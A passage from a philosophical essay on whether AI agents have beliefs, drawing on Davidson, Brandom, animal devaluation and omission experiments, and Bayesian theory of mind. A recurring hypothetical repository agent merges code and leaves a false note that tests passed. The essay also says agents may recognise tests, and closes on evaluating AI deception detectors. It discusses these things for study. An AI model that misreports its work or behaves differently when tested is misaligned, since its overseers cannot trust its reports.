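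Ludwig replies that a second creature doesn't help identify which cause a belief is about. Suppose two people watching the television news cry out at the same moment. The picture on the screen caused both cries, but so did the broadcast signal, the studio and the reported event. In the same way, the cow stands out among the shared causes only because human beings naturally notice cows. If an interpreter may rely on that fact when there are two creatures, she may also rely on it when there is only one.

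An investigator can also run an experiment to find out whether the repository agent's state is about the tests or only about the log file. She can damage the log while leaving the program in working order, and the agent doesn't have to know that anyone is watching. If it runs the tests again, it is keeping track of the tests, but if it reports a failure, it is keeping track of the file.

### The lifelong Crusoe

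A lifelong Robinson Crusoe who has never met another thinker would be a problem for Davidson, unlike Daniel Defoe's Crusoe, who learned to speak before his shipwreck. *Rational Animals* discusses such a character, Arthur, invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur is a kind of superdog from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. People observe him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a shiny new metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He tries again more slowly, paces about, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, piles wood on the fire, heats the metal again and succeeds.

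Davidson agrees that the question depends on whether Arthur is surprised, and that if he is, he has beliefs. He objects that Weiss's description assumes Arthur is surprised. But nobody would hesitate to call an English speaker surprised if he behaved as Arthur does. The only reason not to say the same of Arthur is that he has never talked to anyone, and whether that matters is the point in dispute.

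Ludwig suggests a compromise, on which having a concept means being able to apply it when the occasion arises, even if no occasion ever has. So even if belief requires a language, a lifelong Crusoe could have beliefs if he would be able to communicate with someone who landed on his island. The repository agent meets this condition more easily than Arthur does, since it will answer in English when somebody writes to it.

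### Belief as a commitment

Robert Brandom thinks that to believe something is to hold a commitment that others can keep score of. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (Sarkar, 2018) summarises the idea. A parrot may have learned to squawk "that's red" whenever something red appears, but a person who says the same words makes a move in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Whoever makes a claim in this game takes on its consequences and must defend or withdraw it if challenged, and all the players keep score of one another. For example, an employee who signs a job offer commits herself to arriving at nine. If she claims that the offer also entitles her to a travel allowance, the personnel manager can dispute that.

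On Brandom's view, to believe something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge, so a creature that nobody could ever challenge would have no beliefs. That premise is weak, because it describes asserting better than believing. An employee may privately believe that her company will collapse, even though nobody else counts this among her commitments. Brandom could reply that others would hold her to it if they found out, but then belief requires only that others could keep track of her commitments, not that anyone does. Infants expect two toys behind a screen without owing anyone a reason. Keeping track of who claimed what also seems to require beliefs, so it is hard to see how creatures without beliefs could have started doing it.

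Sarkar tries to fit reinforcement learning into Brandom's account by pairing each situation with the action the agent would take in it. The environment then links these pairs, much as Brandom's rules link a claim to its consequences. But the comparison leaves out commitment. When the maze runner goes forward and reaches the next junction, it gets there because of where the walls are, and nobody could reproach it if it ended up somewhere else.

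The repository agent comes closer, because the operator can challenge its statement in the morning that the tests passed, and the agent can then produce the log or take the statement back. An agent that starts each day without its notes is harder to hold to its claims, because it has no record of them.

### How people make one another readable

Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki have developed a related idea, called mindshaping. They argue that people can read one another's minds largely because they have shaped one another to be readable. Parents and teachers train children to say what they think and to act accordingly. If someone says the shop is closed and then walks there to buy milk, other people expect an explanation. Without such pressure, people would behave less regularly, and it would be harder to predict their behavior by attributing beliefs to them.

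This may be true of human beings, but it need not be the only way a system can become predictable. Nobody taught Malcolm's dog to justify itself, and Malcolm could still predict what it would do next. The view is more directly relevant to how long an attribution to a language agent stays reliable. Developers shape their models heavily before release, but nobody continues that shaping while an agent runs overnight. An operator can check whether attributing beliefs to the agent predicts its behaviour as well late in a run as early on.

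### Three ways of being alone

An agent may have no partner during its run, nobody to correct it, or no language learned from others. The table shows how much each absence matters on the different views.

| View | No partner during the run | Nobody who corrects it | No language learned from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No obstacle if it has communicated before | No obstacle if it has communicated before | Rules out belief |
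| Stich | No obstacle | No obstacle | Allows beliefs, but people may be unable to state them |
| Brandom | No obstacle if it can answer for its claims later | Rules out belief if nobody could ever challenge it | Rules out belief |
| McGeer and Zawidzki | No obstacle in a short run | May make it harder to read over time | Removes one of the main ways of becoming readable |

None of these views denies beliefs to an agent merely because it is currently alone. The case for attributing beliefs to the maze runner is much weaker on these views, because it has never had a language, a partner or a critic.

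Interaction with other agents might count as social interaction, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so they may all miss an error. For Brandom's purposes, a single reviewer who disagrees would be more useful than many copies that agree.

### Whether human text can stand in for partners

A language model learns its words from people, but mostly by processing their writing. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald ask whether such a system only passes on what people wrote, as a library does, or has beliefs and intentions of its own, as a librarian does.

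They first defend the library view. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because the author of the original page meant him, even if the page blew into the copier. New sentences can borrow their meaning too. Suppose a simple program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name from its data and prints "Plato was born in 1564". The sentence is false, but it has meaning because the program took its words and structure from meaningful text. Language models also depend on their training text making sense, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. The repository agent's note can therefore mean that the tests passed even if the agent believes nothing, so the operator can't infer a belief just because the note makes sense.

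New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for him and describe him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier text used it for him, so GPT-4 could not have taken that meaning from existing text.

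Perhaps some human being supplied the meaning in another way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who gave feedback during training. Models without such feedback can probably do the task too.
- The makers of the model. They might have built it only to measure how probable sentences are.
- The person who wrote the prompt. A random process could have produced the same prompt.
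- The reader. If a frog croaked something like "rain" before every wet night, listeners could learn from it, but the croak wouldn't be a word.

If the model has intentions, there is no puzzle, because it meant Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence for belief as interpretationists understand it. They also have some sympathy for the opposite answer, that the new names refer to nothing.

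An agent working alone is a harder case. Overnight, the repository agent might create a temporary copy of the code, call it "retry-3", mention it in its notes and delete everything before morning. Nobody had that copy in mind when writing the prompt, and nobody will read the name. Still, ordinary scripts also name temporary files, and their programmers' general intentions cover those names, much as a thermometer maker's intentions cover temperatures nobody has thought about. The name is better evidence of belief if the agent chose it unprompted and then used it to keep track of what it had tried in that copy and avoid repeating it.

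Training text can therefore supply a vocabulary and a large web of statements, including records of people correcting one another, but not the partner Davidson requires, who responds both to the model and to an object they share. The operator's conversation with the agent on the evening before the run comes closer, because both can read the test log and respond to what the other says about it. If that is communication, the agent works through the night like Defoe's Crusoe on his island, alone but having communicated before. But it counts as communication only if the agent understands her, so the conversation alone can't settle the question.

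### What remains if a social view is right

If Davidson is right, the maze runner does not literally believe that the exit is on the left. He accepts that a creature without language can tell things apart, learn and generalise, so one can still say that the runner turns left because turning left has led to reward. If it plans with a model, one can say that in its model, the exit is on the left. People may also keep using "believes" to predict what the runner will do. Davidson thinks this is reasonable with animals, since nobody has a better general way of explaining what they do.

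He is stricter about attributing desires to a heat-seeking missile. Someone who doesn't know how it works might say that it wants to destroy a plane, but a better explanation appeals to the desires and beliefs of the people who built it. The operator can't explain last night's merge that way, because no developer had any belief about last night's tests. In this respect, her agent is more like the dog than the missile.

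If belief required continuing correction by others, even the repository agent would have no beliefs overnight, when no one corrects it. The operator could still say that the notes contained the line "tests passed" and that the program acted on it, or that the agent had belief*, to use Schwitzgebel's term. Either description would let her predict the next merge and correct the notes, but she could no longer call the false summary an honest mistake.

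A simple case gives reason to doubt that belief depends on continuing correction. Suppose the company paid someone to question the agent once an hour, and the agent answered satisfactorily but otherwise acted as before. It would meet the requirement for continuing correction, but the same note would still lead it to make the same merge. The questioning would make the agent more accountable without changing what it took to be true.

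## Testing an agent that does not talk

Because a rat can't say what it believes, psychologists change one thing in its surroundings and watch whether it acts differently. An investigator can do the same with the maze runner, which doesn't use language, and with any agent whose statements she doesn't want to rely on.

### What an action should depend on

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, repeat their 1990 argument that nobody should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires without experimental evidence that the action depends on both. They test for beliefs about means and ends, such as a rat's belief that pressing a lever brings food. If the rat presses because it believes this and wants the food, it should stop once pressing no longer brings food or once it no longer wants the food. These conditions appear as the belief criterion and the desire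 criterion in *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour.

This is a narrow kind of belief, but the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks that attributing any other kind has to start with it. In *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), he argues that only beliefs about means and ends connect directly with what an animal wants and does. Suppose an animal gives a warning call because it thinks a predator is nearby. To attribute that belief, an observer also has to suppose that the animal wants its companions to be safe and thinks that calling will help.

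### Making the outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal acts to get a particular outcome. In a common version, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters then take it to a different box, give it sugar solution there and make it ill. Finally, they put it back with the lever, which now delivers nothing, and compare its pressing with that of a rat that still likes sugar.

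The rat falls ill in a different box so that it can't connect the illness with the lever. The lever has to deliver nothing during the test, because a rat that got sugar it now dislikes after every press would gradually stop pressing even if it pressed only out of habit. If the rat presses less from the start, it must have combined two things it learned separately: that the lever brings sugar, and that sugar is now bad.

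Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill of it, as *The three principles of action* describes. A full rat may be sluggish in general, so it helps to train a second action that earns a different food. If the rat cuts down only on the action that earned the food it just ate, sluggishness doesn't explain the change.

The result depends on how much training the animal has had. A rat that has kept pressing a lever long after learning to do so will often go on pressing after devaluation, even when it has tasted the sugar again and found it unpleasant. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the press, whatever the press now produces. The test therefore measures one action at one stage of training, and a rat that passes early can fail later. Habits may be harder to produce in people. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an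 AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, report that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining them, and failed each time.

### Making the action cancel the outcome

An omission schedule tests whether an animal performs an action because it believes the action brings food. The experimenter delivers food only if the animal doesn't perform the action. An animal that was acting to get food should learn to stop.

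Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal that always came before food. An omission schedule then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The signal stopped predicting food and lost its attraction, so the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson write that such cycles often go on indefinitely. If the pigeon had pecked because it thought pecking brought food, it would have learned from the trials without pecks that waiting worked better, but those trials led it to start pecking again.

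Other animals do hold back when acting would lose them a reward. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, mice learned to press a lever for a reward, and then pressing began to prevent the reward. Females of the BTBR strain cut their pressing sharply within ten minutes, faster than ordinary females did.

An animal may press less simply because food now comes without pressing, so a drop in pressing doesn't prove that it noticed the cancellation. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* controlled for this by pairing rats. One rat in each pair was on the omission schedule. Its partner got the same number of pellets at the same rate, whether or not it pressed its lever. Only the difference in pressing between the two rats can come from the cancellation.

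### Allen and Bekoff's objection

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a claim about belief in isolation. If an animal doesn't change its behaviour, the experimenter can always keep the claim and give up some other assumption, such as that she changed the right thing. They also thought these methods take too little account of how animals evolved and live in the wild.

Allen and Bekoff's more specific objection used an experiment by Hershberger, described in *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances*. Hershberger built a "looking glass world" for hungry chicks, in which the food bowl moved away twice as fast as a chick ran towards it and came closer twice as fast as the chick ran away. The chicks kept running at the bowl. Allen and Bekoff suggested that a chick might still believe that approaching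 brings food, because it succeeded often enough, perhaps 30% of the time, to maintain the belief.

Heyes and Dickinson accept the general point about testing. They never claimed that one failed test settles the matter, and they recommend their criteria for practical reasons. But they think somebody has to specify when it is unacceptable to explain behavior by belief, because people find such explanations tempting even for sunflowers that turn to the light. Against the specific suggestion, they argue that occasional success might explain why a pigeon keeps pecking but can't explain its cycles, in which it starts pecking again just after it has been getting food by not pecking.

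This reply works against the claim that the pigeon pecks because it believes pecking brings food, but it doesn't show that the pigeon has no beliefs. The bird may believe that the signal means food and peck at it without believing that pecking helps, just as a person who knows that a glass floor is safe may still step back from it. Allen and Bekoff similarly denied that beliefs affect behaviour only through reasoning about means and ends. Heyes and Dickinson answer that nobody has explained how to distinguish a reaction caused by a belief in this way from one that involves no belief. That is a good reason not to count the pecking as evidence of belief, but an investigator who wants to know whether the pigeon has beliefs should test its other actions too.

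Heyes and Dickinson argue that evolution makes beliefs harder to identify, because it has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, where even mechanical behaviour will look sensible. An experimenter therefore has to create unusual conditions to tell whether beliefs guide the behaviour. The same applies to an agent that developers have trained for thousands of hours in one kind of maze. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, cautions against relying on any fixed criterion. Chemists compared many samples of gold before they knew its atomic structure, and would have made mistakes if they had first defined it by its colour and density. He thinks researchers should likewise treat definitions of mental states as starting points, which they may revise after comparing species and machines.

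### The rats that were moved from hunger to thirst

Dickinson and Dawson found a case in which a devaluation test would have given the wrong result. Rats had learned to work for sugar solution and for dry food pellets. A thirsty rat has more use for the solution, so if rats act on their desires, making them thirsty instead of hungry should shift their effort towards the action that earns it. This shift occurred only in rats that had previously been given the chance to consume both the solution and the pellets while thirsty.

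The other rats may have known what each action earned without having found out that the solution was good for thirst, so they weren't necessarily acting out of habit. An experimenter who didn't know this would have concluded that their behaviour had nothing to do with desire. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same pattern when they made very thirsty rats less thirsty. The rats worked less for a drink only if they had already had that drink when they were less thirsty. Robert Rescorla's later experiments raised doubts about whether rats always need this experience, so it isn't a general law. But the results still show that an experimenter has to check that the animal's desire has changed before she draws conclusions from its behaviour.

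### Information with more than one use

Devaluation and omission test a belief through a single action, but people use the same belief for many purposes. Someone who believes the sun is shining may go to the beach, or stay home if they worry about skin cancer. Starzak and Newen follow the philosopher Kim Sterelny in calling such information a decoupled representation, because it is not tied to any particular response.

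Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs* lists four criteria that Starzak and Newen propose for animal belief:

1. The animal has information about the world.
2. It can combine the same information with different motives, and so use it for different behaviour.
3. The information has parts that the animal can process separately, such as what is where, and when.
4. The animal can put these parts together in new ways.

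Their own article groups the criteria differently and puts more weight on learning. A believer must also take in new information and revise what it has stored when the evidence changes. This matters for machines because an agent could store well-structured information and never correct it.

| Animal | What it picks up | What it does with the information | How belief-like the state is |
|---|---|---|---|
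| Ant | The smell of oleic acid from a dead nestmate | Carries the body out of the nest | Not at all, since the smell alone predicts the response |
| Piping plover | Which intruders are dangerous, partly from experience | Pretends to have a broken wing and leads the intruder away from its nest | Slightly, since learning changes what sets off the display but gives the bird no other response |
| Scrub jay | Which food it hid, where and when | Looks for worms first, but goes to the peanuts once the worms will have gone bad; hides food again if a rival was watching | Strongly |
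| Rat in an eight-armed maze | That ordinary food in one arm in the morning means chocolate in another at midday | Goes to the right arm at the right time, and can learn a new rule or ignore arms that no longer matter | Strongly |

The plover is the most useful case for judging an AI agent. It learns to ignore people who have come near the nest before without attacking it, but it uses what it has learned only to decide whether to put on its display. An observer who watched only the learning could miss this limit and conclude that the bird believes some people are harmless. A thermostat that adjusted its own set temperature from experience would be flexible in much the same way as the bird.

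Starzak and Newen treat decoupling as a matter of degree, and it can vary within one animal. Vervet monkeys respond to eagles, snakes and leopards each with a particular kind of escape, but they use what they know about one another's relationships for many purposes. An investigator should therefore test each piece of information she is interested in separately. A robot, for example, might use its map for a dozen tasks but its battery reading only to decide when to recharge.

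Flexible behaviour may also be simpler to explain than it seems. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, a computer model that learns only by association reproduced the main patterns in two well-known studies of planning, one with orangutans and bonobos and the other with ravens. Whether this counts against belief depends on what the model associates. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that some associative theories can capture the psychology of belief and desire. An association between an action and its outcome functions as a belief if the animal acts only when it wants that outcome, whereas a direct association between a cue and an action is only a habit.

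### When a belief explains more than a stimulus

*How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (Bennett, 1990) gives a rule for choosing between these explanations, which is to explain behaviour by the belief that P only if the situations in which it occurs share a feature that involves P and share nothing simpler. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical is common to every case, so there is no need to add that the creature thinks food is near.

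In Bennett's example of the warning call, an animal calls whenever it sees a dark patch near the middle of a clear sky. The patch may simply trigger the call. To find out, an experimenter presents other signs of a predator, such as a smell, a rustle or tracks. If the animal calls at dozens of them, she looks for something they share. A faint smell may have been present each time, in which case a single trigger explains every call. But if the situations have nothing in common except that each gave the animal evidence of a predator, then "it thinks there is a predator nearby" is the simplest explanation of the calls. Bennett refers to evidence of a predator rather than actual predators so that his rule allows for mistakes. An animal that calls at a wooden hawk can still be calling because it thinks a predator is near.

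The rule applies easily to the maze runner. Suppose the exit has always been next to a green tile. The runner's success then fits both "it takes the exit to be over there" and "it goes to green tiles". An experimenter can move the tile, remove it, or start the runner from new places. If the runner follows the tile into a dead end, the tile explains its behaviour. If it reaches the exit by many routes and with different cues, only the location of the exit explains all its moves.

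Bennett disagrees with Starzak and Newen about the plover. Bennett accepts that an animal with one unvarying call can show that it thinks a predator is near, provided that many different signs bring on the call. By his rule, the plover could believe that an intruder is dangerous. Starzak and Newen deny that the bird has much of a belief, because it has only one response. Both kinds of test are worth running on an AI agent. Varying the cues helps establish what a state is about, and varying the goals helps establish whether the state works as a belief or as a command to do one thing.

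Neither kind of test works if the investigator can choose beliefs and desires freely, as Dennett did for his lectern. Bennett limits the options by assuming that an animal's desires stay much the same unless something observable, such as a meal, changes them, and by tying its beliefs to what it could have sensed.

Many researchers also follow the rule that a simpler mental explanation is always better. Bennett endorsed this rule in 1990, but by 1991 he thought it was only useful advice, because most minds on Earth happen to be fairly simple. He recommends looking for behaviour that the competing explanations predict differently, and using it to choose between them. This matters more for AI agents than for animals, since nobody knows what kind of mind, if any, to expect from them.

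### Devaluation tests for language agents

Schulz and Scheuber have designed a devaluation test for agents built on language models. Their interest is in psychiatry, where some researchers attribute compulsive behaviour to weak control over goals and others to overly strong habits. Two identical copies of an agent would learn from rewards which response to give to each cue, one with brief training and the other with long training. The experimenters would then make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without mentioning it, or by telling the agents that it is now worthless. The agents would get no feedback in the final test, so they couldn't learn from their choices.

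They would also test whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome. If it doesn't, that would explain why it keeps working for something worthless. If it does, its knowledge isn't guiding its action. They propose switching off the direct pathway from cue to response in agents where it can be separated from this knowledge. An agent whose habits were overriding its knowledge should then stop working for the worthless outcome.

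Schulz and Scheuber propose this experiment but have not run it. They cite an earlier study in which GPT-3, given a choice task in text, showed signs of planning with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes. They have also run an experiment on control, using 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in each pair took the same actions and got the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all 16 pairs, that copy later learned a new task faster. Control over rewards therefore affected the model's later learning, but the experiment did not test whether the model acted for the sake of an outcome.

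Language models, unlike rats, have read about such experiments. Schulz and Scheuber therefore suggest a "told copy", which reads a description of the training but doesn't go through it. If the told copy behaves in the same way as the trained one, the behaviour may only show what the model expects from the text. This is a serious problem for Schulz and Scheuber, who want to learn about a process in people, but it is less serious for attributing beliefs. An agent that stops working for something because it has read that the thing is now worthless is using information to guide its action, wherever it learned to do so. The agent may still have recognised the experiment, though, and be doing what subjects in such experiments do.

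The operator could run a disguised version of the test on the repository agent by leaving a notice, among the project's ordinary messages, that the company will delete the module tomorrow. Merging a fix would then be useless. An agent that was working towards a useful fix should stop, or at least ask whether to continue, while an agent that merges after every fix will merge this one.

### An early false-belief test on maze agents

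Developmental psychologists use a story to test whether children understand false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally can be wrong will say that she will look for the marble in the basket.

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues adapted this test for reinforcement-learning agents in small grid mazes. The agents could see only part of the maze, and had to visit a marker before going to the object they had learned to prefer. When an agent reached the marker, the researchers sometimes swapped the objects' positions. An agent that could see the swap tended to change course, while one that couldn't carried on towards the place where its preferred object had been. A second neural network, which had learned to predict moves by watching many agents, also predicted this difference.

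The study mainly tested whether the watching network could allow for what an agent had not seen. The agents' own behaviour matters more here. They acted on stored information about where the object was, even when it was out of date, as we would expect if they had false beliefs. But they used that information for only one purpose, so the result doesn't rule out something like the plover's fixed response. Later grid-world studies of language agents go further by looking inside the model.

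### A worked test for a delivery robot

Suppose a hospital robot delivers supplies at night in an empty corridor. It learned from rewards and uses no language. A green button releases a meal tray, a blue button releases a bag of linen, and the robot earns one point for delivering either. An investigator wants to know whether the robot presses the buttons because it believes they release these items. For comparison, she writes a program that presses each button as often as the robot did at the end of its training, whatever happens.

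Once the robot has learned to deliver both items reliably, she saves its state and starts 100 copies from it. Each copy chooses once between the two buttons, and she stops it before anything comes out so that it can't learn from the test. The robot presses green in 49 cases, and the control program presses green in 51.

**Devaluation.** She takes the robot to a side room with no buttons and has it deliver trays and bags, but trays now earn nothing. When she then offers it one of each, it takes the bag 38 times out of 40, so it has registered the change. She makes 100 copies of this robot and returns them to the buttons. Only 12% press green, compared with 52% of the control program's runs. The standard error of this 40-point gap is about 6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. She then goes back to the saved state and makes linen worthless instead of trays. Of 100 copies, 87 press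 green, which shows that being in the side room didn't by itself make the robot avoid the green button.

**Reversal.** She starts again from the saved state, with both items worth a point, and covers the green button. A bag now drops out at the end of every minute unless the robot pressed blue during that minute. The robot can still learn. She also runs a second copy of the robot, which gets a bag whenever the first does but whose button does nothing.

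| Minutes | Robot's presses | Presses by the copy with a dead button | Control program's presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 21–40 | 11 | 16 | 18 |
| 41–60 | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| 61–80 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 81–100 | 1 | 11 | 18 |

The robot presses 37 times and so gets 63 bags, while the control program gets 10. The copy with the dead button also presses less over time, because bags arrive whether or not it presses. It still presses 11 times in the last 20 minutes, so the robot's presses drop to 1 largely because pressing cancels the bag. A robot that reacted like the pigeon would have pressed something like 18, 7, 2, 12 and 17 times in the five 20-minute periods. The investigator should repeat this with perhaps ten pairs of copies, since one pair's presses over 100 minutes are not independent.

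These results support the claim that the robot believes the green button releases a tray and the blue button releases a bag. They don't show that it can use this information for anything except deliveries. If the developers can give the robot a new goal without retraining it, she can add one more test. She keeps trays worthless but gives the robot a point for emptying the green dispenser so that a cleaner can wash it. Suppose 83 of 100 copies now press green, compared with 12 before. The robot would then be using the same information for a different goal, as the scrub jay does, and a rule such as "avoid green" could not explain its choices.

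### How such a test goes wrong

The robot might fail because it lacks a skill. If its camera can't tell green from blue in dim light, it will press both equally often after the devaluation, exactly like the control program. To check, the investigator can reward it for pressing only blue, in a task where nothing else affects the reward. If it presses blue 96 times out of 100, it didn't fail because it had trouble telling the colors apart. If it presses blue only 55 times, the investigator can't learn anything about its beliefs from the devaluation test.

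Training can also lead a robot to pass the test without acting on what items are worth. If the developers had put the robot through thousands of devaluations and rewarded it for switching, it might have learned to avoid the button for whichever item had just changed in value. A robot following that rule would pass every devaluation test. To detect the rule, the investigator can use the side room to make trays worth three points instead of none. A robot that follows the rule will avoid the green button, while one that acts on what trays are worth will press it more. A language agent needs the same check, because it may have learned how such experiments usually turn out.

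Finally, the agent may never have registered the change, as happened with the rats that had not tasted the solution while thirsty. To check for this, the investigator offered the robot a tray and a bag in the side room. If it had still taken trays half the time, the investigator could have concluded nothing from its later presses of the green button. With software, the change can also be lost between the side room and the test. If the program restarts the robot from a state saved before the devaluation, the robot being tested has never carried a worthless tray, and it will press green as readily as it did when its training ended.

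## Finding out which belief an agent holds from its actions and reports

Devaluation and similar tests can show that an agent acts on beliefs. To explain a particular action, an investigator also has to find out which belief led to it. The action itself is evidence, but different beliefs can lead to the same action if the agent's desires differ too. The agent's reports count as evidence only if they are related to how it acts.

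### Working backwards from an action

The standard method is to assume a rule for how beliefs and desires produce actions, and then use Bayes' rule to reason from the action back to its causes. For each pair of a belief b and a desire d, the observer estimates how likely the action a would be. She then combines this with how plausible the pair was beforehand:

P(b, d | a) = P(a | b, d) P(b, d) / Σ P(a | b′, d′) P(b′, d′),

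where the sum covers every pair she is considering.

Agents make mistakes, so the rule for P(a | b, d) has to allow for bad choices. A common one is

P(a | b, d) = exp[−βC(a)] / Σ exp[−βC(a′)],

where C(a) is what it would cost, for example in steps, to satisfy the desire by starting with action a if the belief were true. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it takes the cheapest option.

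Psychologists developed this method to model how people infer one another's mental states. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) modelled how people attribute beliefs and desires jointly. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) also modelled how people infer what a moving agent has perceived.

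*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a Bayesian model to infer a player's beliefs from its moves in a puzzle. The player must reach one of four gems, but some gems are behind locked doors and some of the keys are in closed boxes. If a player who needs a blue key walks past box 1, it presumably doesn't think there is a blue key in that box. The model's ratings of statements about the player's beliefs correlated at 0.92 with those of 100 human participants. A simpler model, which assumed that players always move closer to their gem and never detour for a key, correlated at only 0.04.

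These results show that people's interpretations of behaviour roughly match the formula's output, but not that those interpretations are right. The experimenters also stipulated that the player knew where every key was, so its beliefs could not be false. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) treats the agent's beliefs and the state of the world as separate unknowns. An investigator of AI agents needs this separation, but it greatly increases the number of possibilities. If the world could be in any of ten states and the agent spreads three equal units of confidence over them, there are 220 possible beliefs to consider, before counting desires.

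### Two explanations of the same move

Suppose the maze runner can plan and take on new goals without retraining. It stands halfway between two closed boxes, one holding the key to a red door and the other the key to a blue door. The observer doesn't know which key the runner believes is in which box, or which door it wants to open. The whole trip takes 6 steps if the runner goes to the right box first, and 10 if it goes to the wrong one first. With β at 0.5, the runner starts towards the box it thinks it needs with probability 0.88.

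The runner goes left. The observer started with all four pairs equally likely, and the table shows how her probabilities change.

| Where the runner thinks the red key is | Door it wanted on the first trial | Chance of going left | Probability after it goes left | Probability after the second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Red | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Left | Blue | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Right | Red | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
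| Right | Blue | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

After the first move, the observer has nearly ruled out two of the pairs, but she has learned nothing about the belief by itself. The probability that the runner thinks the red key is on the left is 0.44 + 0.06, which is still one half. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, since the two most likely pairs predict the same move every time.

For the second trial, she restores the runner to its saved state, so that it hasn't looked in either box, and gives it the goal of opening the red door. The two leading pairs now predict different moves. The runner goes right, which raises the probability that it thinks the red key is on the right to 0.88. One more such trial with the same result would raise it to 0.98. She can also infer that the runner probably wanted the blue door in the first trial.

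The operator faces the same problem, since her repository agent may have expected the tests to fail and only wanted to close the task. She could restore a copy of the agent from just before the merge and ask it to list, without running anything, the known problems the next developer should deal with. An agent that believed the tests had passed would have no reason to mention them, while one that expected them to fail should list them. This works only if the new goal leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged. That is a fairly safe assumption for the maze runner, but a language agent might take a request for known problems as a hint that there are some.

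### How choices can fix a probability

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent's choices can determine its probabilities even if nobody knows in advance what it wants. According to a blog summary by Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, the theorem shows that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function under some probability distribution. We can call that distribution the agent's belief. Coherence requires, for example, that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

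A bet shows how this avoids the trade-off between belief and desire. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward if the tests passed and the same reward if a random number from 1 to 100 is 70 or below. If it has no preference between the two offers, it is treating the chance that the tests passed as 70%. The size of the reward doesn't matter, because it is the same in both offers. The agent only has to want the reward, and to want it equally whether or not the tests passed.

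No log contains anything like the range of choices that Savage's theorem requires, and no real agent is perfectly coherent. Wilder still thinks some standard of rationality is unavoidable, because any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre combination of beliefs and preferences. The observer of the two boxes relied on such a standard when she assumed the runner usually goes to the box it thinks it needs.

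### Which belief people mention

An observer who knew everything an agent believed would still have to choose which of those beliefs to mention. The repository agent presumably also believed that the project had a main version and that its fix changed one file, but the operator mentioned neither.

Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, studied this choice by showing 41 people animations of a player looking for keys in boxes. For each of 18 scenarios, participants ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to offer each one as a description. The researchers compared these rankings with three measures: how probable each statement was given the player's moves, how much a listener would learn from it, and how relevant the belief was to the player's actions. A belief scored high on relevance if the player would probably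 have made the same moves with it and different moves without it.

Causal relevance predicted the rankings best, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.43 for informativeness and 0.36 for probability. Informativeness and probability together reached 0.68. If a player walks to box 1, people would rather say that it thinks the blue key is there than that it believes box 2 is empty, even when the second statement is almost certainly true. The researchers deliberately chose statements that were all plausible, so the low correlation for probability doesn't mean that people don't care about the truth.

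The operator is therefore probably saying more than that the agent had a certain belief. Her manager will understand her to mean that the agent would not have merged without the belief, which is close to List's condition for a difference-making cause. Such explanations also come to mind naturally, which is a risk. "It believed the tests had passed" can seem better supported than it is because it would explain the merge so well.

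### Why conversation alone is weak evidence

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why asking a language model what it believes often fails. If we know any two of what an agent believes, wants and does, we can usually make a good guess at the third. We can usually assume that animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate, and work out their beliefs from what they do. Nobody has a comparable list of desires for language models, so both their beliefs and their desires are unknown.

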